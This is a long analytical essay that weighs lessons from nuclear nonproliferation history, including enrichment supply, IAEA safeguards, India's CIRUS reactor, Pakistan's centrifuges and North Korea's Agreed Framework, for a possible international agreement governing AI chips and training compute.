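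In practice, states have bargained case by case and ended up somewhere between the two positions. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States. South Korea refused. According to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*, Seoul argued around 2013 that an advanced nuclear state and emerging supplier should be free to enrich and reprocess material of American origin, and the renewed agreement of 2015 left most of the question to later talks. Iran claimed an absolute right to enrich. The 2015 deal let it do so under tight limits, while the United States denied that it had recognised any right. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites.

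Chip factories would raise a similar dispute in an AI agreement. A right to use AI for peaceful purposes would not settle whether states also had a right to make the chips, and a state that already made them would be very unlikely to sign a text that left that open to its rivals' interpretation.

### How cheap American fuel discouraged enrichment elsewhere

Enriched uranium met more of the tests of a good inducement than anything else the United States supplied. Reactors needed it continuously, the supplier could withhold it, and uranium enriched for power reactors could not be used in a bomb without further enrichment. It was also hard to replicate, because enrichment plants of the time were among the largest factories in the world and used some of the most electricity. The American government had built three such plants for its weapons programme, and by the mid-1960s they had spare capacity.

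In 1956 several Western European governments were considering a joint enrichment plant. That November, the United States published prices for enriched uranium well below what such a plant could have offered, and most of the governments lost interest. The low prices removed the commercial reason for enrichment, but France also wanted material for bombs. It built its own plant at Pierrelatte, which was producing uranium for weapons by 1967.

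By the early 1970s, American plants enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. Then reactor orders grew beyond what the plants could supply. In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, stopped signing new enrichment contracts and made some already negotiated ones conditional. The White House wanted private firms to build the next plant, but Congress never agreed on terms.

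Brazil was one of the customers left in doubt. In 1975 it ordered up to eight reactors from West Germany in a package that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Western Europe had begun building its own enrichment capacity before the 1974 halt, which vindicated the decision. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded an enrichment venture in 1970, and France had started another with several partners in 1973. In 1978 Congress made exports conditional on safeguards over a buyer's entire nuclear programme and applied the rule to existing customers too, which gave buyers another reason to doubt American promises.

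By the mid-1980s the American share of the enrichment market had fallen to about half, and in 2022 American reactor operators bought roughly a quarter of their enrichment from Russia. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2020) describes the United States as once central to the nuclear trade but now building relatively few new reactors, at home or abroad. American agreements still carry strict conditions, but a buyer who dislikes them can go to Russia, China, France or South Korea. In 2019 the IAEA opened a small fuel reserve to reassure buyers about supply.

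The United States had the enrichment plants, the lowest prices and a strategic interest in remaining the world's supplier, but failed to build capacity ahead of demand. A government that offered foreign users access to scarce AI compute would face similar pressure to serve its own companies first, and any customers it turned away would learn, as Brazil did, that they could not rely on it.

### The line that inspectors check

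A bargain that offers help with peaceful uses and forbids military ones needs a way to tell them apart. In the nuclear case, inspectors can do this mostly by physical measurement. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion, while bomb designers usually want about 90 percent. An inspector can measure the uranium-235 share in a sample and weigh the material, and the results don't depend on what the owner intends.

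The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It audits operators' records, measures samples, and uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures compiled in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

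The line is less sharp than these numbers make it look. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives but lets states hold highly enriched uranium under safeguards. The same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material, and a state that has enriched uranium to 4 percent has done roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90 percent. Suppliers also blurred the line. The United States started with a limit of 20 percent but later shipped fuel enriched to about 90 percent for more powerful research reactors, and from 1978 it spent decades helping their owners switch to less enriched fuel. Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded facilities until the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

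Even so, the IAEA has a quantity to measure, a threshold that signals danger, and some time between that signal and a bomb, and none of these has changed since 1953.

### Whether AI has a weapons-grade equivalent

In a paper on the lessons of Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author argue that a similar exchange for AI is difficult because AI "lacks an obvious 'weapons-grade' equivalent". A model that finds software flaws for a company's engineers can also find them for an attacker. Nothing in its weights corresponds to an enrichment level, and there is not yet a reliable way to verify that an advanced system is safe. They add that intense competition makes it hard for a leading state to commit credibly to safety. They also argue that chip controls could deepen divisions and provoke the race that the controls are supposed to prevent.

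Hatz and her co-author suggest defining the line by what a model can do. Governments would agree in advance on capability triggers, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Development could continue until an evaluation showed that a model had reached a trigger, and specified precautions would then apply. This adapts what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls an if-then commitment, a promise that a developer will have certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability.

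Capability triggers would target the danger directly and leave most uses of AI alone. They would also apply equally to states that make their own chips and states that import them. But it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a different prompt or a little more training may bring the ability out. Testers would also need access to a state's best models, which are among the things it would most want to hide. And a trigger would identify a dangerous model only after someone had built it, whereas a uranium inspector can raise the alarm at 20 percent enrichment, while the material is still some way from a bomb.

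### The argument that nonproliferation is the wrong model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and its most important geopolitical use is the bomb. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can control as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Third, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. The article instead recommends bodies that set standards for widely available technology, like those for aviation and telecommunications.

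AI's wide usefulness makes the line harder to draw but could make the inducement larger. Many states could do without nuclear power, so losing it was a modest penalty. Losing access to useful AI across its economy would hurt a state much more, unless it could supply the same services itself.

The objection about inputs is correct about chips but overstates the scarcity of uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common. The capacity to enrich it was scarce for decades, until more states learned how. The article predicts the same for chips, as Chinese companies replicate what TSMC, ASML and Nvidia can do. In Lawfare, O'Keefe likened excluding states from chips to controlling highly enriched uranium. If both comparisons hold, the nuclear record suggests that controlling an input delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it. Safeguards remained useful after that control weakened, because states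 such as Japan allowed inspectors into plants they had built themselves.

The most damaging of the three objections is that AI's value grows gradually. With no single threshold, a state can gain a little by slightly exceeding a limit, and other members must decide whether a small breach is worth a crisis. The article accepts that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Most drafters of AI treaties modelled on the NPT start from the opposite judgement.

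### A line made of computation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from the NPT. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a much fuller draft. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement.

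They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. So they limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Amount of material and its share of uranium-235 | FLOP in a training run |
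| Free of approval | Very small quantities, with IAEA exemption | Training below 10²² FLOP |
| Allowed under monitoring | Peaceful use of nuclear material | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Forbidden | Nuclear explosives | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Amount that calls for attention | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent |
| Change over time | None | Training needs for a given ability fall about threefold a year |

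Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily use a small unmonitored cluster for a forbidden run. Larger clusters would have to operate in declared facilities, where inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. With 2025 methods, running a model can use much slower connections between chips than training one, so inspectors could also limit connection speeds. Scher and colleagues compare this with IAEA safeguards, under which a state may have nuclear material if inspectors can confirm its peaceful use.

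Chips are physical, expensive and necessary in large numbers, which partly answers the objection that AI has no line that inspectors could check. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that a nuclear-style system could suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, needs substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. A state's own chips would meet that last condition just as well as imported ones, if the state let inspectors in.

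The difficulty is in the table's last row. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years a run at 10²² FLOP will produce what a run at 10²⁴ produces now. To keep the threshold in place, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Hatz notes that the comparison between chips and uranium is also weak because chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find, and because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them without limit.

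The line between training and running models may also fail to separate safe activity from dangerous activity. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that this judgement would become harder to rely on as models improved, since a model good enough at AI research could help to build its successor just by being run. The permitted use would then contribute directly to the forbidden one, as if power stations made bombs during normal operation.

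### What the draft would offer a chipmaking state

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the proposal's drafters describes nuclear power as the compensation the NPT gave to states without weapons. The corresponding benefit in the draft is that members could own and make AI chips and use them for approved purposes without other members acting against them. Outsiders would face a presumption against anyone selling them chips or chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join.

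A state that makes its own chips can do those things without permission unless others are ready to stop it with sanctions or sabotage, so the incentive depends on that threat. The drafters anticipate that a member might acquire a chip industry and then withdraw. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need consensus in the agreement's governing council, which could also cap members' annual chip production.

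The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. As in the NPT, China would be among the states that run the system, whereas Article IV's promise of technology was mainly for the other states. China would get an American halt to frontier training and the right to verify it with its own inspectors. China might also want the kind of help Turkey wanted in 1955, depending on whether the United States has anything China cannot soon make for itself.

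## Did peaceful nuclear assistance spread the bomb?

Peaceful nuclear assistance helped some states build the bomb. India made its first nuclear explosive from plutonium produced in a research reactor that Canada had given it. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuges whose designs one of its citizens had copied while working for a European contractor. But most states that received nuclear help never tried to build a weapon, and researchers disagree about how much each kind of help raised the odds of proliferation. The answer affects how often the designers of an AI agreement should expect states to convert shared technology to prohibited uses if they offer it as an inducement.

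To build a usable weapon, a state has to produce fissile material, assemble a device that detonates it, and fit that device to a missile or aircraft. Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, describes producing the material as by far the hardest of these tasks. A state can produce it either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel for its plutonium. Both processes also have civilian uses, so a state can openly ask for help with them.

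### From a Canadian research reactor to India's 1974 test

Canada offered India a research reactor in 1955 under an aid programme for Asian members of the Commonwealth, and the two governments signed an agreement in 1956. The design followed that of a reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. The United States supplied about 21 tons of heavy water, and the reactor was named CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor United States. It started up near Bombay in 1960.

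A reactor like CIRUS suits a state that wants plutonium, because it doesn't need enriched fuel that a supplier could withhold. India made half of the first load of fuel itself and later made all of the reactor's fuel. CIRUS could produce roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year. India promised both suppliers to use what they provided only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement included a system of inspections to check this, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

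India still had to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. It built a reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964. Fuhrmann counts the plant as India's own achievement, although India bought chemical equipment for it from the United States and Europe, and American training helped considerably. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, India said the plant would supply plutonium for a future programme of breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume.

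China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and within weeks the Indian government authorised research on nuclear explosives. Indian scientists designed the device, including the conventional explosives that compress the plutonium and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. On 18 May 1974 they detonated it under the Rajasthan desert, using about six kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, of a kind that might be used for mining or excavation, and claimed that it had kept its promise. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, and it suspended nuclear assistance within days of the test and ended it in 1976.

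Canada and the United States supplied the CIRUS reactor, its heavy water, much of the training and some of the reprocessing equipment. India supplied the fuel and the reprocessing plant, designed the bomb and decided to build it. In 1985 Indian engineers finished a larger heavy-water reactor of their own, so India could probably have made a bomb without CIRUS, but years later than it did.

### The Tehran reactor and Iran's plutonium experiments

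The link between assistance and weapons work is much weaker in Iran. The United States signed a cooperation agreement with the Shah's government in 1957 and supplied a small research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967. According to Fuhrmann, it exported six kilograms of highly enriched uranium to fuel the reactor. That was about a quarter of what the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. The United States stopped cooperating after the 1979 revolution, and Argentina later adapted the reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent.

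Between 1988 and 1993, Iranian scientists placed about seven kilograms of uranium oxide in the reactor, where neutrons turned a small part of it into plutonium. They had made the oxide from depleted uranium that Iran imported in the 1970s. They then dissolved about three kilograms in shielded boxes at the same research centre and separated the plutonium. They did not report this work to the IAEA, even though the reactor was under its safeguards.

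Iran admitted to the experiments in 2003, after an opposition group had exposed its secret enrichment site at Natanz. It first said the work had ended in 1993, then conceded that its scientists had purified some of the plutonium in 1995 and 1998. The plutonium totalled a fraction of a gram, while a bomb takes several kilograms. The scientists had also used the reactor to produce polonium-210, which has a few civilian uses but can help to trigger a nuclear weapon.

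The American reactor gave Iran a source of neutrons and some practice in reprocessing. The Iranian scientists made the samples, separated the plutonium and hid the work. Iran's main route to bomb material has been enrichment, using technology it acquired from Pakistan's suppliers. But Iran also used the reactor to justify enriching further. In February 2010, after talks on supplying new fuel for the reactor had failed, it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and said that the reactor needed it. Reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons grade.

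### How Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist trained in Europe, took a job in Amsterdam in 1972. His employer did research for the Dutch partner in URENCO, the joint British, West German and Dutch enrichment venture. URENCO was developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The spinning pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Passing the gas through many centrifuges in sequence enriches it further and uses far less electricity than the older American plants did.

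Pakistan already had a weapons programme. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, dates its launch to January 1972, soon after Pakistan lost a war with India. When India tested its device in 1974, Khan wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services. That autumn he spent about two weeks at URENCO's plant in Almelo, helping translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He copied designs and collected the names of companies that made the parts. Dutch officials became suspicious in 1975 and his employer moved him to less sensitive work, but nobody arrested him, and he left for Pakistan that December.

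In 1976 Bhutto put Khan in charge of his own laboratory, which built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Pakistan bought hardened steel tubes from a Dutch firm, valves and gas-handling equipment from Swiss firms, and electrical inverters from Britain. Many of these sales were legal because export controls covered complete centrifuges but few of their components. The engineers spent years learning to make the centrifuges run reliably. They produced their first enriched uranium in 1978 and weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s. Miller notes that China also gave Pakistan several bombs' worth of highly enriched uranium around then. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

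No government had agreed to give Pakistan centrifuges. A. Q. Khan stole the designs while working on a civilian fuel project, and Pakistan then bought the parts, built the plant and got it working. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. R. Scott Kemp, whose research Miller cites, argues that a state with relatively modest technical skills could develop centrifuges without outside help. If he is right, the theft mainly saved Pakistan time.

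### Did states with more assistance seek the bomb more often?

Fuhrmann tested whether cases like India's fit a wider pattern. His dissertation and the article that followed, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), draw on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. For each state in each year, he counted the agreements that had so far entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He estimated how this count affected the rate at which states without a weapons programme started one, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, military disputes, alliances and political system.

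In the dissertation, each additional agreement raises that rate by 11 percent, or by 12 percent with another published list of programme start dates. Fuhrmann also finds that states with more agreements are more likely to succeed in building a bomb. He argues that assistance gives a state technology and trained people, which make a bomb easier to build. It also creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a scientific community that may want to explore explosives. He cites South Africa, whose officials said that their weapons programme grew out of a "technological can-do mentality" that American help had encouraged. He concludes that even training scientists raises the risk.

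An 11 percent increase is small in absolute terms because few states start a weapons programme in any given year. In the data Miller uses, which cover a similar period, this happens about once in every 400 country-years (a country-year is one state observed for one year). An 11 percent increase makes it about once in every 370. The effect is larger for a state that signs many agreements. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in its rate at 88 percent, which is 11 percent for each of the eight added agreements. Effects in his model compound, so his estimate implies an increase of about 130 percent.

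The result is also less firm than a single percentage suggests. When Fuhrmann includes only the number of agreements, each one raises the rate by less than 2 percent. Many of the states with the most agreements were rich and had little reason to seek a bomb. By 2000, Japan had 122 agreements, Italy 112 and Belgium 93. With one of the two lists of dates, most versions of the estimate are statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

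Other influences are much larger. An enduring rival multiplies the rate nearly tenfold, and industrial capacity multiplies it about fourfold. Fuhrmann also counts every agreement equally, so a deal to train a few scientists adds as much to a state's total as a deal to build a power station.

Political scientist Matthew Kroenig has studied the most dangerous help separately. According to Fuhrmann, Kroenig defines sensitive assistance as helping a state design or build nuclear weapons, supplying it with weapons-grade material, or helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve states have received such help since 1950, and Kroenig finds that they were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France, for example, secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing facility starting in the late 1950s.

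Kroenig finds no such effect for ordinary civilian assistance. Fuhrmann suspects that this is because Kroenig's indicator records when a state first gets help with a research or power reactor and ignores any later assistance. In one version of Fuhrmann's own model, sensitive help makes states far more likely to start a weapons programme, but in others the effect is statistically insignificant. Sensitive assistance may mostly help states that have already decided to build a bomb.

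Even help from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, may carry some risk. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, studied the agency's technical cooperation programme for its members. It found a link between proliferation and aid related to the fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium mining to the treatment of used fuel. Most of the agency's projects are in fields such as medicine and agriculture, which give a state much less that it could use in a weapon.

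### Did the help cause the programmes, or follow them?

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as his article. Selection is a problem for any causal reading of his figures, because states that want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian help. The help may therefore be a sign of their ambitions rather than a cause.

Iraq fits this objection well. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who worked on its weapons programme, said that Iraq decided in 1973 to acquire a research reactor, a fuel factory and reprocessing facilities, all meant to look like preparation for nuclear power (quoted by WISE International). Sweden also designed its early energy programme partly to provide plutonium for weapons.

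Some of Fuhrmann's other findings strengthen the objection. In the part of his dissertation on why suppliers help, he finds that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers also favoured states with which they shared an enemy, and a state with a dangerous enemy has reasons to want a bomb even without assistance. Fuhrmann controls for rivalries and military disputes, but no set of variables can fully capture how threatened a government feels.

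India's case is evidence against the view that assistance and weapons programmes are linked only because states that want the bomb seek assistance. The defence analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fuhrmann quotes, observed that Canada and the United States gave most of their help before India had revealed a strong interest in nuclear explosives. India's leaders may have wanted to keep the option open from the beginning, but by the time China tested a bomb, the CIRUS reactor had given them that option at low cost. Fuhrmann's method also reduces the selection problem a little. He relates the start of each weapons programme to assistance accumulated over many years, which should reduce the weight of deals that a state seeks just before it starts.

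Assistance and motive most likely reinforced each other. A state with no serious enemy could accept a great deal of nuclear help without seeking a weapon, as Belgium did. The same help made a weapon easier to build for a state in India's position, which already had reason to consider one. Fuhrmann similarly concludes that assistance raises the risk most in states that face security threats.

### Do nuclear power stations lead to weapons?

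Miller studied nuclear energy programmes instead of cooperation agreements, and counted a state as having a programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. From 1945 to 2009, 28 states with programmes never pursued the bomb. Seventeen states pursued it after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Only five of them had an energy programme before they started pursuing the bomb, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

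Some critics claim that Miller's own figures show a higher yearly rate of starting weapons programmes in states with nuclear energy. That is true if reactors under construction count, and false if they don't:

| Miller's data, 1954–2000 | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Number of starts this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
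| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |

Miller does not call the higher rate in the top row statistically significant, although WISE International, which makes this claim, does. He reports a p-value of 0.10, which means that a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if energy programmes had no effect. The usual standard is one in twenty. The comparison also depends on only four weapons programmes. One of them began after the war with Iraq had stopped work on Iran's unfinished power station. Leaving Iran out raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26 in a simple model that adjusts only for the passage of time.

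States with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme easier. After accounting for this, Miller estimates that a state with a reactor operating or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. That increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while industrial capacity alone multiplies the odds by seven. When he also accounts for political conditions, such as rivalries and alliances, the estimate for energy programmes becomes negative.

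The group's complaint that Miller favours the results that suit him is therefore unfair, since he publishes the higher rate and explains why it shrinks. Its other criticism, about how he classifies Iraq, is better. He counts Iraq as having no energy programme because it never began building a power station, but it used plans for nuclear power as a pretext for buying equipment and sending hundreds of scientists abroad for training. Miller measures what happens when states build power reactors, so his result does not cover states that only said they would.

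Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases. His data rule out the view that nuclear power commonly leads to the bomb, but not a moderate increase in risk.

Energy programmes also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Among states that pursued the bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired it, compared with three of the eight without. Counting North Korea as a state with an energy programme changes these figures to five of ten with one and two of seven without. Miller thinks counting it that way would be a mistake, because North Korea hid its reactors for years and did not connect them to power lines. Using two other lists of weapons programmes, he finds no clear advantage for states with nuclear energy, however he classifies North Korea.

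### Which kinds of help mattered

Fuhrmann and Miller appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things. More than twenty states in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA assistance may raise the odds of proliferation, and argues that energy programmes do not. The results fit together reasonably well once they are arranged by the type of help:

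| Type of help | What it gives a state | Evidence on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | Bomb material, a way to make it, or a weapon design | Kroenig finds that recipients were more likely to get the bomb |
| Fuel-cycle projects run by the IAEA | Skills close to those for making bomb material | Brown and Kaplow find a higher risk of proliferation |
| Cooperation agreements of all kinds | Training, research reactors, materials and information | Fuhrmann finds that each one raises the rate of starting a programme by 11 to 12 percent |
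| Power reactors | Electricity, trained staff, and plutonium in used fuel that the state must still separate | Miller finds no reliable effect |

Sensitive assistance is the most dangerous kind because it removes the hardest task in building a bomb. But the category is too narrow if it covers only enrichment and reprocessing plants, because it then misses CIRUS, a research reactor that ran on fuel India could make and produced plutonium well suited to weapons. No inspector monitored it. The Tehran reactor was also a research reactor, but it was small, it relied on foreign fuel, and the IAEA had access to it. Iran used it to make a fraction of a gram of plutonium.

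The size of a benefit is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Power stations cost far more than research reactors or training courses, yet they appear to have done less harm per state that received them. The danger depends more on how much of the remaining work the benefit does for the recipient, and on whether the provider can see how the recipient uses it. Know-how, the term K in the participation condition, is especially hard to monitor.

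Assistance can bring a state close to a bomb even if it never builds one, and counting only states that built bombs misses this effect. Miller cites data showing that 21 states have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and that 15 of these had nuclear energy programmes. Such states could build a bomb fairly quickly. Some scholars think this ability gives them leverage in negotiations and helps them deter attacks. Either advantage would mean that other states had to offer them more to keep them in the treaty.

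### Why energy programmes restrained some states

Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, because the programme exposes the state to detection and gives it something to lose from sanctions.

A weapons programme is easier to detect when the state also has an energy programme, because the energy programme buys equipment from foreign firms, gives intelligence agencies visible sites and known scientists to watch, and usually comes with safeguards. Miller tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 states that were pursuing the bomb. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time when the state had an energy programme and 52 percent when it did not. But they overestimated it 48 percent of the time with an energy programme and 15 percent without one, so closer attention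 mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. The governments that declassified these documents may have withheld some of the most embarrassing failures.

States with nuclear energy programmes were also more likely to be punished. The United States had nonproliferation sanctions in force against them in 29 percent of the years they were pursuing the bomb, compared with 9 percent for other states. An AI agreement might benefit from similar scrutiny, but members who habitually overestimate what a rival is doing could also abandon an agreement that the rival is keeping.

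Sanctions hurt more when a state needs foreign supplies. When Miller wrote in 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common kind. Taiwan and South Korea both started weapons programmes in the 1970s and nuclear power programmes soon afterwards. At a meeting in Taiwan in 1977, most officials said they had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea risked losing American fuel and equipment and Canadian reactors, just after the 1973 oil crisis had shown how vulnerable its economy was. Both gave up their weapons programmes by the end of the decade. Washington had also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, so the threat to nuclear supplies was only part of the pressure.

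Sweden is a more useful example because it had a realistic way to avoid dependence. It planned to use natural uranium and heavy water, which would have let it make plutonium with little outside help. But it got its heavy water from the United States, which discouraged military use, and by 1963 its energy officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors came with American inspections and produced plutonium less suitable for bombs. Sweden had other reasons not to build a bomb, but these commercial decisions made that choice harder to reverse.

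Four states acquired the bomb despite having energy programmes. France deliberately chose reactors that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and it built the bomb before Washington adopted a strict nonproliferation policy. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other priorities in the region. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because much of the world was also punishing them for apartheid, so the sanctions gave them no reason to comply.

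Miller does not discuss self-sufficiency as a separate problem, but his argument implies that it weakens sanctions. A state that makes its own reactors and fuel loses little when foreign suppliers cut it off, as the French planners understood. He does consider the related decline of the United States as a nuclear exporter, and suggests that Washington could use access to trade, finance or military protection instead. That worked to some extent against Iran, but Iran's economy was much smaller than China's, and the United States persuaded many other governments to help isolate it.

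Self-sufficiency affects detection less. Foreign intelligence agencies have fewer chances to infiltrate the supply chain of a state that no longer buys from abroad, but the state still has large sites and well-known scientists. If China made all its own AI chips, satellites could still see its largest data centres, though not what was running inside them.

An AI inducement would therefore have to do for China what cheap American fuel did for Sweden, and give it a lot to lose by leaving even though it could manage alone. Sweden's planners accepted dependence because they trusted the supplier and saved money. China would be harder to persuade, because it has been turning away Nvidia chips to gain independence.

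## Have benefits restrained states that already had the technology?

Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes while they still needed foreign reactor fuel. North Korea, India and Iran are closer to a China that makes its own chips, because each could already make plutonium or enriched uranium without a supplier when other governments offered it benefits for restraint. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, and Iran kept to tight limits on enrichment for a little over three years. India opened some of its reactors to inspectors and has kept them open, but it never accepted a limit on its weapons.

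### North Korea's plutonium freeze

North Korea had already made one concession in the hope of getting foreign reactors. According to Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*, it joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise consider its request for light-water reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed before delivering any, and North Korea kept inspectors out of its new plants until 1992. By then it could produce plutonium without help. A small reactor at Yongbyon made about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

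IAEA samples showed that North Korea had reprocessed used fuel more often than it admitted. It announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it unloaded fuel from which it could have extracted plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration was preparing sanctions and considering an air strike when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted talks. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October.

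The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished, and steps towards normal relations. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites an estimate that this was 45 percent of North Korea's yearly need for heavy fuel oil. In return, North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two much larger reactors. It also let inspectors guard 8,000 used fuel rods, which held 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. It would dismantle the plants only as the new reactors were completed, and it would have to account to the IAEA for its past plutonium before the key nuclear parts arrived.

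Most of the deal's value to the United States came from stopping work on the two unfinished reactors. 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015), by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes a 2002 CIA estimate that those reactors would have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than 40 times the output of the small reactor.

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium called KEDO to supply the benefits, and it fell years behind. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, the members argued over who would pay. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. The Agreed Framework did not forbid this, but Japan suspended its $1 billion contribution, and Congress cut the money for oil and then restored it with new conditions, including progress on missiles. KEDO signed the main construction contract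 in December 1999 and poured the first concrete in August 2002, although the first reactor was due in 2003. By then the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported a general expectation that the reactors would not be finished until well after 2010.

The oil deliveries came closer to what the United States had promised. They were irregular, but KEDO had delivered more than 2.9 million tons by November 2001, and the schedule called for about 3 million by the end of that year. The yearly cost of the oil rose from about $30 million to over $100 million, and Congress had to approve the money each year.

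North Korea meanwhile secretly bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. The Bush administration confronted it in October 2002, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, restarted its reactor and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel. It tested a bomb in 2006. That year KEDO abandoned the reactors it had been building, after spending $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion.

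Critics say the deal was a mistake from the start. A Hoover Institution account objects that it rewarded a flagrant breach of the NPT with a large nuclear power station and left open whether North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb. Lewis replies that North Korea kept its promises on plutonium, and that the centrifuges gave Washington a reason to negotiate a further deal. John Bolton, a senior official who opposed the agreement, later called the intelligence about the centrifuges "the hammer I had been looking for".

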